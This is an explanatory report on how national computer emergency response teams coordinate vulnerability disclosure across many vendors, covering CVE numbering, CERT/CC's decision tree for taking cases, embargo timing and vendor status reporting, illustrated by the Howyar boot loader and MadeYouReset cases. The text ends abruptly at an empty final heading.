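# How national computer emergency response teams coordinate vulnerability disclosure across many vendors, and what changes with AI

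## What coordinated disclosure is and who coordinates it

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means telling those who can fix a security flaw about it privately first, then telling the public once a fix is ready or a deadline passes. A vulnerability is a weakness in software, hardware or a procedure that lets someone defeat a security control. The person who finds one can usually handle disclosure directly with the company if only its product is affected, but when many companies' products are affected, someone must identify those companies, tell them all in confidence, and get them to publish at the same time. National computer emergency response teams (CERTs), which many countries call computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs), do much of this work.

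### One boot loader in seven products

In July 2024, researchers at the security company ESET found a flaw in SysReturn, a system recovery program from Howyar Technologies. SysReturn starts before the operating system, using a small program called a boot loader. Most personal computers protect this stage with Secure Boot, a feature that has the firmware check each boot program against lists of trusted and forbidden signatures and run only those that pass both checks. Howyar's loader carried Microsoft's signature, so the firmware let it run. The loader then read a second program from a file and ran it with Howyar's own code, bypassing the standard function that would have checked that program's signature too. An attacker who put a malicious program in the file could run it before Windows or Linux started. Code that runs this early can survive a reinstallation of the operating system.

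Six companies besides Howyar sold recovery products with the same loader. Correcting all seven products would not have fixed the vulnerability, because an attacker with administrator rights could copy an old version of the loader to almost any computer that trusted Microsoft's signature, even if none of the products had ever been installed there. Microsoft had to add the old versions to its forbidden list, and the owners of the computers had to install the updated list.

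On 9 July ESET reported the flaw to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that the US government sponsors. Two weeks later CERT/CC agreed to help, with publication set for 21 October, and by 5 August it had reached the affected companies. Their first patch, on 20 August, fixed the reported flaw but introduced another with the same root cause, which ESET found when it reviewed the patch. A second patch came eight days later. In September ESET and Microsoft agreed to move publication to 14 January 2025, the day Microsoft revoked the old loaders. The delay probably helped more people than it hurt, because four of the seven products, going by the dates in their version numbers, had no corrected release until 27 November, five weeks after the date first set for publication.

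The public record of the case has large gaps, although ESET called the vendors' cooperation smooth. CERT/CC's *Howyar Reloader UEFI bootloader vulnerable to unsigned software execution* (2025) lists two vendors as affected, two as not affected and 21 as "unknown". The unknowns include Howyar and Microsoft, although both acted on the flaw, and four of the seven companies that sold the loader are not listed. Red Hat, which distributes Linux, did not ship the loader but declared itself affected because its customers would need the new forbidden list. CERT/CC notified one computer maker, Supermicro, only in April 2025, nearly three months after publication.

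### Who does what

ESET was both the finder of this flaw and its reporter, the person or organisation that passes a vulnerability on. A vendor is anyone who makes or maintains an affected product, including companies, volunteer maintainers of open-source software and developers of AI models. CERT/CC was the coordinator, a third party that carries information between reporters and vendors and manages the timing of publication. Disclosure that needs action from more than one vendor is called multi-party disclosure.

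A deployer is the organisation that runs the product. After the vendor repairs the product once, deployers must install the fix on every copy they run, and much of the danger arises between those two steps. The participants kept the flaw under embargo, an agreed period of secrecy, from the report in July until publication in January. In *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), CERT/CC reduces the process to two questions that everyone who knows of a flaw keeps asking: what should I do about this, and who else needs to know? The process ends when there is nothing left to do and nobody else needs to know.

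### Full, private and coordinated disclosure

A finder can choose full or private disclosure instead of coordinated disclosure. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once. This warns users and pressures the vendor to act quickly, but it also informs attackers, who can make better use of the information than anyone else until a fix exists. Under private disclosure, the finder tells only the vendor, which then decides whether to tell anyone else. Attackers remain unaware of the flaw only until one of them finds it independently. A vendor that does not fear publicity can also leave the flaw unfixed indefinitely, while customers cannot protect themselves because they do not know about it.

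Coordination became the usual compromise because it gives the vendor time to fix a flaw without letting it block publication. According to CERT/CC, most vendors and researchers in traditional computing now allow some time for a fix before wider publication, though makers of connected household and industrial devices are far less consistent. The arrangement depends on the vendor responding. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned in *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, which orders federal agencies to publish disclosure policies, that a reporter who hears nothing back may assume no fix is coming and go public to force one, and may then do the same by default in future.

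Many people once called coordinated disclosure "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC advises against the term because vendors thought it was irresponsible to publish without a patch, while finders thought the same of taking too long to make one. Security researchers still disagree about how long to wait before publishing, how much technical detail to release and whom to tell first.

### Shared code and shared designs

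A flaw can affect many vendors because they all embed the same component, as with Howyar's loader. One corrected version then works for all of them. The hard part is finding out who ships the component, since its supplier may not know which products use it and a product may carry no outward sign of it.

Vendors can also make the same mistake separately, by each writing their own version of a flawed protocol or design. In August 2025 CERT/CC published a note on "MadeYouReset", an attack that can overwhelm servers through the control messages of HTTP/2, a protocol that browsers and web servers use to exchange pages. The vulnerable HTTP/2 software had been written independently by different programmers, so no single patch could cover it. Each vendor had to examine its own code and write its own fix if needed, and some may have found that they had already built the feature safely. In such cases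 the coordinator can more easily list the vendors that may be affected, because vendors tend to advertise the protocols they support, but it has to wait for many more fixes.

### Who assigns CVE identifiers

The Howyar flaw affects seven products and is covered in several advisories, so people need a way to tell that they are discussing the same flaw. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, an international catalogue of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, identifies it by a single number, CVE-2024-7344.

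The CVE Program authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities to issue these numbers. Many are vendors that number flaws in their own products; others are researchers, coordinators and national CSIRTs. There were 24 in 2016 and more than 400 by 2024. In 2026 ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, counted 510 in 42 countries.

Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the numbering authority whose remit best fits the flaw, often the vendor, gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that authority declines or does not respond within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of numbering authorities. If the Root judges the vulnerability to be real, it must have another authority assign the number within a further 72 hours. If a product's supplier is not a numbering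 authority, an authority of last resort usually assigns the number, such as the one run by MITRE, a US non-profit.

The distinction between shared code and shared designs decides how many numbers a flaw gets:

- If products are vulnerable because they contain the same code, the authority must assign one number for all of them.
- If vendors have each implemented a specification insecurely when a secure way existed, every known vulnerable implementation gets its own number.
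- If the specification leaves no secure way to use it, a single number covers everyone.

A CVE numbering authority should assign separate identifiers if it is unsure whether products share code or whether a design can be implemented securely. The number of CVE identifiers is therefore a poor guide to how many vendors a coordinator had to contact, because one identifier can cover products from seven companies and one design error can lead to dozens of identifiers.

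Authorities should assign a number whether or not a fix exists, and can do so during an embargo so that it is ready on publication day. If nobody ever discloses the flaw, they must reject the number.

US organisations still largely control the programme. In April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program* (2026), CISA was its sole sponsor, MITRE ran it, and they were the only top-level Roots. ENISA, a Root for European organisations since November 2025, was working to become one too. By August, ENISA had 20 numbering authorities under it.

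### From the Morris worm to a network of coordinators

CERT/CC grew out of the emergency caused by the Morris worm, a self-copying program by a Cornell graduate student that began spreading through the early internet on 2 November 1988. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimates that it infected 6,000 of about 60,000 connected machines. As William Scherlis recalled in Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security*, he and Stephen Squires, two computer scientists at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, led the response over 72 chaotic hours while universities analyzed the worm separately. The network was so clogged that one warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away.

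The two then recommended a permanent team, and DARPA set it up at the Software Engineering Institute on 14 November. In its announcement the next month, DARPA (1988) reasoned that computers and networks had become too varied for any single organisation to keep enough expertise in-house to respond alone. The team was to build a network of contacts among technical experts, site managers, industry and government, and to serve as a focal point for identifying and repairing vulnerabilities. The second duty grew into vulnerability coordination, and by the mid-2010s the institute's team had secure channels to about 800 software developers.

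Its founders expected other teams to follow, and FIRST, a worldwide forum for such teams, formed in 1990. Scherlis saw the spread of teams as a success for the original idea, and said that if there were a single team for everyone, "nobody would trust that team sufficiently."

The main bodies today differ a good deal in their legal standing:

- CISA, part of the US Department of Homeland Security, coordinates flaws that put critical infrastructure at risk. It also sponsors CERT/CC, whose web platform, VINCE, long served both organisations' cases.
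- JPCERT/CC, an independent non-profit, coordinates with vendors in Japan.
- Britain's National Cyber Security Centre belongs to the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.
- The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre is a government body under the justice ministry.
- Each EU member state has its own national CSIRT, and the teams cooperate through a network that ENISA supports. Luxembourg's CIRCL (2026), for example, takes reports from researchers and since May 2026 has also assigned CVE identifiers.

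In July 2026, CISA, the US National Security Agency and the Japanese, Dutch and British bodies jointly issued *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (CISA, 2026). It uses "supplier" where most of the older literature uses "vendor". According to the NSA's summary (NSA, 2026), a national CSIRT or other intermediary can either supplement a supplier's own disclosure programme or stand in for one.

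Most of these bodies cannot order a vendor to fix anything. CERT/CC is part of a university and disclaims any authority even to declare its own recommendations correct. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but these agencies are deployers. Its legal authority for coordination, set out in CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, is to receive information about vulnerabilities and develop procedures for disclosing them. If a vendor ignores CISA or refuses a reasonable timetable, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, whether or not a patch exists. Laws in the European Union and China now require vendors to report certain flaws to the authorities, but a reporting duty does not itself give a coordinator the power to compel a fix.

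The threat of publication is an awkward one to rely on. Publication embarrasses the vendor and lets deployers take precautions, but if no fix exists, it also gives attackers the same advantage as full disclosure. When many vendors are involved, some of the harm falls on customers of companies that cooperated but needed more time. Coordinators therefore get most of their results by knowing whom to call and having the trust of both researchers and vendors.

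### Two meanings of "AI"

AI enters this work in two ways that have little to do with each other.

Some flaws in AI systems are ordinary programming errors, which programmers can correct as they would in any other software. In March 2026 CERT/CC published a note on one in MS-Agent, a toolkit for building AI agents. The toolkit failed to clean the commands it passed to the computer's command line, which let attackers run their own code. Other flaws arise from the training data or the model itself, and there may be no faulty line of code to correct and no obvious vendor to correct it. CISA includes AI among the technologies it covers, and under the CVE rules a numbering authority cannot refuse to assign a number solely because the product is an AI system.

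AI systems can also find flaws, mostly in conventional software, and the difficulty there is the number of reports. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA's CVE program shake-up*, reported that the CVE Program had published more than 67,000 records by mid-September 2026, with 96,000 forecast for the year, and attributed the growth to AI-assisted research. The steep rise in the number of organisations able to issue identifiers has probably added to the total, so the figures do not measure AI's share. Whether a person or an AI system found the flaw, a coordinator still has to check each credible report, trace the affected vendors and agree a disclosure date with them.

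## How a coordinator decides which reports to take

A coordinator does not take every report. When a researcher and a company are already working on a fix together, a third party may have little to add, and working on their case leaves less time for cases where nobody responds. CERT/CC has published its reasons for accepting or declining a case, including a table of every combination of answers its analysts can give. CISA uses its own version of the same method, under a law that ties its work to critical infrastructure.

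### From the form to a case

A report to CERT/CC usually starts on its online *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, where the reporter names the product and version, then describes the flaw and the conditions an attack needs. A proof of concept (a working demonstration of the flaw) helps but is optional. Reporters may use a pseudonym, and CERT/CC gives a reporter's contact details to vendors unless the reporter asks it not to.

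The form feeds into CERT/CC's VINCE platform. CERT/CC's *Case Handling* explains that the reporter gets an email with a tracking number, and the report stays "Pending" while the coordinators decide whether to take it. The coordinators can post questions on the report, but the reporter has to log in to read them, so reporting without an account may delay the case. CERT/CC promises a response within three days, but acceptance can take longer. In the Howyar case, ESET waited two weeks.

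In deciding, CERT/CC considers whether:

- the vendor has not replied, or has stopped replying, typically for about two weeks
- the flaw affects several vendors, which one reporter would struggle to coordinate alone
- the flaw could cause nationwide or worldwide damage, as flaws in the internet's basic protocols can
- the reporter and the vendor would benefit from a mediator
- the reporter wishes to stay anonymous
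- the vendor has fixed a critical flaw without clearly documenting the fix.

An undocumented fix matters because deployers are less likely to install an update if they do not know it closes a security hole. CERT/CC treats the conditions as factors to weigh and does not say how many a report must meet, though its decision tree is more exact.

### Seven questions, three outcomes

The tree is part of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method that Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019) at the Software Engineering Institute proposed in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*. An analyst answers a short set of fixed questions about a vulnerability, and the combination of answers leads to an action. Suppliers, deployers and coordinators use different trees because they make different decisions. A supplier decides how urgently to write a fix, and a deployer decides how soon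 to install it. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Coordination Decisions*, a coordinator decides whether to take up a report and, separately, whether to publish anything about the flaw.

For the decision to take up a report, the analyst answers seven questions, set out in CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Vulnerability Coordination*:

1. Are the details of the flaw already public?
2. Has the reporter made a good-faith effort to contact the supplier?
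3. Is the report credible?
4. Does one supplier have to deal with the flaw, or several?
5. Are the suppliers responding and taking part, or are they silent?
6. How useful is the flaw to an attacker? This depends on whether attackers can automate the attack and whether each system they break into is worth a lot to them. The flaw is "super effective" if both are true, "efficient" if one is and "laborious" if neither is.
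7. What is the effect on public safety? The answer is "minimal" if any harm would be negligible and "significant" if it would be worse than that.

CERT/CC can decline a report, track it or coordinate the case. If it declines, it may ignore the report, or tell the reporter to approach the vendor and publish if the vendor does not respond. Tracking means watching for changes without taking any overt action. Coordinating can mean leading the whole case or doing a smaller job, such as reproducing the flaw, giving advice or assisting another coordinator.

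Two of the questions work as gates. CERT/CC declines a report that is already public, or one whose reporter has not tried the supplier, unless the flaw involves several suppliers, is super effective and has a significant effect on public safety. For credible reports that pass both gates, the outcomes are as follows:

| Usefulness to attackers and effect on safety | One supplier, responding | One supplier, silent | Several suppliers, responding | Several suppliers, silent |
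|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laborious, minimal | Decline | Track | Decline | Coordinate |
| Efficient, minimal | Decline | Coordinate | Decline | Coordinate |
| Super effective, minimal | Decline | Coordinate | Coordinate | Coordinate |
| Laborious, significant | Decline | Coordinate | Track | Coordinate |
| Efficient, significant | Track | Coordinate | Track | Coordinate |
| Super effective, significant | Track | Coordinate | Coordinate | Coordinate |

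Whether suppliers are responding affects CERT/CC's decision more than how many suppliers there are. CERT/CC coordinates in five of the six situations where a single supplier is not responding, but in only two of the six where several suppliers are all responding. Of the 192 combinations in the full table, 150 lead CERT/CC to decline the report, 15 to track it and 27 to coordinate. These figures do not show what share of real reports CERT/CC declines, because some combinations must be far more common than others.

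The full table also conflicts with CERT/CC's written explanation on one point. CERT/CC says it declines any report that is not credible, but 18 of the table's 96 combinations with a non-credible report lead to "track" or "coordinate". All 18 involve a flaw that would be serious if it were real. An analyst might reasonably want to monitor such a report, but CERT/CC does not give that as the reason.

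### A report from four printer makers' customer

Suppose a researcher who manages office printers finds that four manufacturers have each made the same mistake in their own software for a network protocol. She wrote to all four two weeks ago and has had no reply, and she has not published her findings. Her report is credible. An attacker could automate the attack but would gain little from each printer, so the flaw's usefulness to an attacker is rated "efficient". Nobody would be hurt, so the effect on public safety is rated "minimal". Given all these facts, CERT/CC would coordinate the disclosure.

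If the four printer manufacturers had replied and started work on the flaw, CERT/CC would decline the case. If the flaw were in hospital pumps instead, where an attack could injure patients, and the manufacturers were responding, CERT/CC would track the case. If the person reporting the flaw had not yet written to the printer manufacturers, CERT/CC would decline, perhaps advising her to contact them first and come back if they did not answer.

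The tree handles mixed responses from suppliers badly. If two of the manufacturers reply and the other two stay silent, an analyst can still only mark the suppliers as active or unresponsive. In the printer case, that choice alone determines whether the team coordinates or declines. Mixed responses are likely whenever many vendors are involved, so analysts presumably often have to use their own judgement.

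### Why a severity score is not enough

Many organisations rank vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. The score mainly reflects the flaw's technical characteristics, such as how hard it is to exploit and how much damage an attacker could do to the affected system. It does not account for whether suppliers have responded, although the manufacturers' replies would change CERT/CC's decision about the printer flaw. CERT/CC can also decline a flaw with a very high score if the only supplier is already fixing it.

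SSVC has drawbacks too. Each question has only two or three possible answers, and SSVC cannot rank reports that get the same answers, which a coordinator short of staff may need to do. Its results also vary by user. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* states that it is not a one-size-fits-all system, and CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* describes a separate tree that CISA built for its own priorities. One of these coordinators may therefore accept a report that the other would decline.

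In their joint guide of July 2026, CISA and its partner agencies recommend that suppliers use both methods, SSVC to decide which reports to deal with first and CVSS to describe a flaw to customers in the published record. CISA has also been relying less on severity in its advice to deployers. CISA (2026) announced that it would end its weekly CVSS-based bulletin on 28 September, as part of a shift towards ranking flaws by evidence of exploitation and exposure.

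### CISA's authority and five steps

CISA's power to receive reports and set disclosure procedures comes from section 659 of title 6 of the US Code, *National cybersecurity and communications integration center*. The section establishes a centre in the Department of Homeland Security to carry out some of the CISA director's responsibilities. CISA summarises subsection (c)(12) as covering vulnerabilities "relating to critical infrastructure". Subsection (n) lets the Secretary of Homeland Security develop the disclosure procedures with industry.

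CISA's remit is broad. The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and CISA includes medical devices, open-source software and ordinary IT systems among the technologies it covers. Many flaws in widely used products probably qualify because some hospital, utility or bank uses those products. CERT/CC has no such legal test, but it also gives weight to possible nationwide damage.

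CISA divides its disclosure process into five steps. *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (Bean, 2026) describes how analysts carry them out. Bean leads the disclosure team at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that supports CISA in this work.

1. **Collection.** CISA takes reports from researchers and vendors, searches public sources and does its own analysis. Analysts check existing CVE records and old cases to make sure the flaw is new, then open a case. (Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for AI-found flaws, also removes duplicates.)
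2. **Analysis.** Analysts put the researcher and the vendor in touch and ask the vendor to confirm the flaw. A testing laboratory can assess its technical impact if necessary.
3. **Mitigation coordination.** The vendor works on a patch, while the analysts mediate between its development schedule and the researcher's deadline. If no patch is possible, they look for other ways to reduce the risk.
4. **Application of mitigations.** CISA allows affected users some time to protect themselves before it makes the flaw public.
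5. **Disclosure.** The researcher and the vendor review a draft advisory, then CISA publishes it with a CVE record.

The testing laboratory helps CISA take cases in which a vendor is silent or uncooperative, because it can check a patch or proposed workaround when neither the vendor nor the researcher will.

### One platform becomes two

CERT/CC built VINCE in 2020 to replace a process that relied heavily on encrypted email, which CERT/CC considers error-prone, especially at scale. Each case has a shared discussion that the coordinators, the reporter and the vendors can read, so CERT/CC does not have to relay every message. Anyone who joins late can read everything posted earlier. Participants can write privately to CERT/CC, but not to each other. Vendors also use VINCE to record whether their products are affected.

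This openness makes it important to check who joins, because a member of a vendor's group can see that vendor's cases, including details of unfixed flaws. CERT/CC's *For Vendors* describes a two-person check for new users whom CERT/CC does not already trust. After that, CERT/CC prefers to let an administrator at the vendor manage membership, since the administrator is better placed to know who works there.

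On 17 September 2026 CISA stopped relying on VINCE, which CERT/CC kept, and opened a new platform called VINCE-NT (for "New Technology"). CISA hosts and manages the new platform itself, according to *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026). *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026) lists improvements as CISA describes them, including a simpler form, better tools for prioritising reports, automated steps in publishing advisories and stronger support for cases with many parties. CISA had not answered questions about the security changes and the automation when French published.

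CISA planned to move active cases to VINCE-NT over the following weeks and have a case coordinator tell participants the date. Inactive cases stayed in VINCE. After 17 November, reporters who wanted CISA to act had to use VINCE-NT, although CERT/CC still accepted reports through VINCE.

Before filling in a form, a reporter now has to decide which organisation should handle the flaw. CISA is the natural choice for a flaw in industrial control equipment, and CERT/CC for one that affects many software vendors but has no obvious link to critical infrastructure. Many flaws fit both descriptions. If someone reports to both, two teams may contact the same vendors about the same flaw unless the teams notice the overlap. Picking the wrong one may lose time, though CERT/CC advises coordinators to try to pass a report outside their scope to a more suitable team. That transfer now has to cross between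 separate platforms run by different organisations, and vendors with cases on both will have to keep track of two sets of discussions.

There is little public evidence of how the move went, and no figures seem to have been published on how many cases moved or whether any were delayed. Between the launch and the November deadline, CISA was also losing its head of vulnerability response, Lindsey Cerkovnik, according to *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 23 October 2026). Nothing suggests that she left because of the platform, but the timing cannot have made the change easier.

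### When a supplier should ask for help

Suppliers, as well as researchers, can bring in a coordinator. In the joint guide, CISA and its partners advise suppliers to consider using an intermediary, depending on their needs and their staff's skills. For instance, a company without a security team could have a national CSIRT act as the main contact for researchers, assess reports and assign CVE identifiers within its remit. An intermediary can also publish an advisory for a supplier that cannot put one on a website. The agencies recommend coordinators such as CISA particularly for complex cases with many parties, although in doing so they are recommending their own services.

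They also tell suppliers to read an intermediary's policies first and make sure it does not use non-disclosure agreements or similar terms to prevent coordinated disclosure. This applies both to coordinators and to commercial bug bounty programmes, which pay researchers for finding flaws.

Suppliers cannot count on a coordinator to take every case. Under CERT/CC's decision tree, a report about a single supplier that is already responding never leads to coordination, however dangerous the flaw. A small company that answers its email but does not know how to write an advisory could therefore be left without CERT/CC's help. CISA's separate tree may treat such a company differently, and the joint guide gives suppliers good reason to ask for coordination, but it does not oblige CISA or any of the other agencies to agree.

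## Notifying the vendors, keeping the embargo and publishing

The public record of MadeYouReset, an HTTP/2 attack disclosed in August 2025, includes enough dates and vendor statements to show most of what happens after CERT/CC accepts a case.

### How MadeYouReset works

HTTP/2 lets a browser send many requests over one connection, each in its own "stream", and a server can limit how many streams a visitor has open at once. Either side can cancel a stream, which then no longer counts towards the limit. CERT/CC explains that many servers kept working on a request after cancelling its stream. An attacker could therefore open a stream, send a deliberately faulty control message that made the server cancel it, and repeat this quickly. The server would count few open streams while abandoned requests used up its processor time or memory.

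Gal Bar Nahum, Anat Bremler-Barr and Yaniv Harel of Tel Aviv University found the MadeYouReset attack. It resembles Rapid Reset, a 2023 attack in which the attacker's computer cancelled the streams, and some defences against Rapid Reset also stopped the new attack. The developers of the Go programming language, for example, had capped the number of requests a server would work on at once, so it made no difference whether the attacker or the server cancelled a stream. In *MadeYouReset*, an account from the internet company Cloudflare, Forster, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) judged that such defences had left relatively few implementations vulnerable.

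### Finding the affected vendors

CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* calls a supply chain "vertical" when vendors share a component and "horizontal" when they made the same mistake separately. MadeYouReset involved both kinds. The developers of the web server Apache Tomcat and the networking toolkit Netty each made the mistake in their own code, and Red Hat, which distributes both, inherited it from each.

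A coordinator can put together a list of vendors from several places:

- The reporter usually knows some of them.
- Coordinators keep directories of vendors' security contacts. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) also recommends FIRST's own directory to vendors looking for others with similar products.
- A software bill of materials lists the components inside a product.
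- Vendors already in the case can name their suppliers and customers. A vendor that hears of a case this way can ask CERT/CC to add it.

A bill of materials helps most with vertical cases, where the flaw is in a shared component. If every vendor had one and the coordinator could search them all, finding the products that contain Netty would take minutes. A bill of materials can't show whether a company's own HTTP/2 code contains the same mistake. Even for shared components, a vendor may need time to work out which of its products are exposed. Cisco told CERT/CC that it wrote no HTTP software of its own but that its products might contain affected libraries, and it sent customers to a database to look up each product.

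One way to deal with the uncertainty is to notify many vendors. CERT/CC's list for MadeYouReset has 119 vendors, at least three of which replied that they did not supply the feature. One of these, the Rust programming language's security team, answered on 28 May, long before publication, that Rust's standard library contained no HTTP code. Asking such a vendor takes little effort, but it adds people to the embargo who have nothing to fix.

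Coordinators miss some vendors even when they notify many. According to CERT/CC, a coordinator is "almost guaranteed" either to overlook a downstream vendor or to have some vendors waiting for others to catch up. A product that contains a flawed library may become a component of something else. In Android, a fix to a library may have to pass from the library's developer to Google, then to the phone's manufacturer and the mobile network, before it reaches the phone's owner. *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street*, a 2026 study of the software built into devices, similarly notes that researchers commonly report a flaw in some devices and leave an unknown set of others that may have it too.

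When a vulnerability affects many vendors, even finding working addresses for them becomes hard. CERT/CC once identified more than 23,000 Android apps that failed to check secure connections properly, and coordinated with thousands of vendors. Researchers who try to warn the people running vulnerable systems, such as website owners and network operators, have the same trouble on a larger scale. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) identifies the lack of a scalable way to find reliable contacts as a central challenge. Ben Stock, Giancarlo Pellegrino and Christian Rossow reached a similar conclusion about websites nearly a decade earlier.

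The last vendors to hear of a flaw often learn of it from the public announcement. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* treats publication as an important way to identify unknown downstream vendors and make contact with them for next time. Relying on publication is reasonable when there is no other way to reach these vendors, but their customers are exposed while the vendors start work.

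### Telling everyone at once or in waves

In a horizontal case, there is a good argument for telling every vendor at once, because each has to write its own fix and cannot start until it knows about the vulnerability. In a vertical case, downstream vendors cannot finish their work until the component's maker has a fix, so the coordinator can tell the maker first and the others later. This limits knowledge of the vulnerability to a smaller group for longer.

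When one vendor's component is at fault, CERT/CC generally contacts that vendor, helps it develop and test a patch if necessary, and helps notify the downstream vendors. If possible, the downstream vendors receive the patch privately before publication. If the component's vendor never replies, CERT/CC tries to warn the downstream vendors before the deadline, sends the component's vendor a reminder and publishes the vulnerability.

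Notifying vendors in waves gives those in the last wave less time to test the fix and plan their own releases. CERT/CC says it aims to give all affected vendors as much information as possible, as early as possible, but it makes an exception for vendors it does not trust. Its *Response Pacing and Synchronization* acknowledges that coordinators sometimes withhold notice from a vendor that is unlikely to cooperate. This protects other vendors' customers but puts that vendor's own customers at greater risk, and they may know nothing about its record.

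CERT/CC seems to have told many vendors about MadeYouReset at about the same time. At least seven responded between 28 and 30 May, including Netty, which has its own HTTP/2 code, and Wind River, which said its products were or might be affected through upstream components. In a newer HTTP/2 case, CERT/CC notified both Apache Traffic Server and Citrix on 5 May 2026 (Jaconski, 2026).

CERT/CC asks each vendor whether the vulnerability is real, whether a recent or upcoming release fixes it, when a fix might be ready if not, and whether the vendor needs more information. A vendor can also start the process by reporting a flaw in a library it uses, and CERT/CC will withhold that vendor's name from the other vendors if asked.

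Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC may also disclose the flaw to anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, including unaffected vendors, outside experts and its sponsors. It may also tell critical infrastructure sites that it believes are at risk.

### Agreeing how long to wait

CERT/CC advises participants to set an embargo as early as they can and to agree on its terms. If they cannot agree, they can appoint someone to lead the case or ask a coordinator to settle the dispute. In its own cases, CERT/CC makes the final decision about what to publish on its site and when. The reporter still owns the information and can publish it elsewhere at any time. Vendors are in a weaker position, since an embargo is a courtesy to them unless a contract provides otherwise.

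Most negotiations start from a default deadline, and these vary:

- CERT/CC publishes after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. It has used this period since October 2000, when CERT/CC (2000) announced the rule in almost the same words as today's policy.
- CISA has no general default. It considers whether attackers are already using the flaw, how much harm it could do, and how long a fix or workaround will take. Its 45-day option, counted from the first attempt at contact, is only for unresponsive or uncooperative vendors.
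- Many researchers allow 90 days, a period that Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made familiar.
- VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which the security company last revised in March 2026, allows vendors 120 days to fix a flaw or publish an advisory. In the meantime VulnCheck may give its own customers the details so that they can protect themselves.

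CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* puts the normal range at 45 to 90 days. The periods are hard to compare exactly, partly because they don't all start at the same point. The period in CERT/CC's policy starts at the initial report, while the one in its guidance to vendors starts at the first attempt to contact them. In the Howyar case, ESET waited two weeks for CERT/CC to agree to help, which would have used up almost a third of a 45-day period that started at the initial report.

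CERT/CC considers 45 days "a pretty tough deadline" for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. It also rejects waiting for every fix, because frustrated finders may then publish on their own. It may publish sooner if there is evidence of attacks, or wait longer if a fix requires changes to a technical standard or the core of an operating system. If a cooperative vendor has a good explanation for a delay, CERT/CC suggests that an extension may be better.

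Cases with many vendors need more time because more companies have to finish their fixes, but they also involve more people who could leak the vulnerability. CERT/CC therefore advises participants to consider a shorter embargo for larger cases. It also suggests that a vendor might allow a longer embargo when it knows most of its downstream vendors and they need time to include its fix. Both pieces of advice can apply to the same case, and CERT/CC leaves participants to weigh them.

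Vendors that cooperate and stay in touch can probably expect some flexibility on the 45-day deadline. CERT/CC published MadeYouReset on 13 August, 77 days after the earliest vendor statement. It published the HTTP/2 flaw of 2026 on 16 July, 72 days after notifying Apache Traffic Server and Citrix. The Howyar embargo lasted just over six months from ESET's report. These three cases are too few to give a typical figure.

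### Affected, not affected or unknown

During the embargo, CERT/CC asks each vendor for its status and an optional statement. By default, only the coordinators can see these before publication, but a vendor can choose to share them with everyone in the case. The published note includes any statement word for word.

CERT/CC defines the three possible answers in a way that differs from what many vendors would expect:

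- "Affected" means that at least one of the vendor's products has or had the flaw. It includes products the vendor has already fixed, no longer supports or does not intend to fix, because customers may still be running them.
- "Not affected" means that the flaw never applied to the vendor's products. A vendor that advises customers to take any action at all will find this answer hard to justify.
- "Unknown" covers a vendor that is still investigating, as well as one whose own definitions differ and that prefers to point to its own advisory.

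If CERT/CC disagrees with a vendor's answer, it can add its own comment, called a coordinator addendum, but the vendor's position stays in the note.

The MadeYouReset note, which CERT/CC last revised in March 2026, lists 119 vendors, of which 12 were affected, 28 were not and 79 had an unknown status. Seven months after publication, deployers therefore still couldn't tell from the note whether two thirds of the vendors were affected. In *'MadeYouReset' HTTP/2 flaw lets attackers DoS servers*, Halfacree wrote for The Register that the finders had to coordinate with more than a hundred affected vendors. The note does list that many vendors, but only a tenth of them have confirmed that they were affected.

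A vendor can be listed as "unknown" even after it has responded and finished checking. Cloudflare learned of the flaw in May and, according to Forster and colleagues, confirmed that its systems were not susceptible, but its status is still unknown. IBM is also listed as unknown, although the note includes a separate CVE identifier for the flaw in IBM's WebSphere Liberty server. Tempesta, which makes a web security product, is listed as unknown beside its own statement that the current version is not affected.

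The definite answers also need careful reading. Mozilla is listed as affected because many of its websites ran on vulnerable servers, but the software it ships, such as Firefox, was safe. The Zephyr Project, which makes an operating system for small devices, answered on 29 May that it was "likely to be affected" and was investigating, and its statement still said so the following March. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, is listed as not affected because its developers do not consider the behaviour a vulnerability. Under CERT/CC's definitions, "unknown" might be a better label for that kind of disagreement.

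Deployers who use software to read such notes get even less information. CERT/CC's machine-readable version supports only two statuses, "known affected" and "known not affected", so the 79 vendors whose status is unknown have no status in it. CERT/CC also warns that this version mainly identifies vendors and does not list specific products.

### Publishing on the same day

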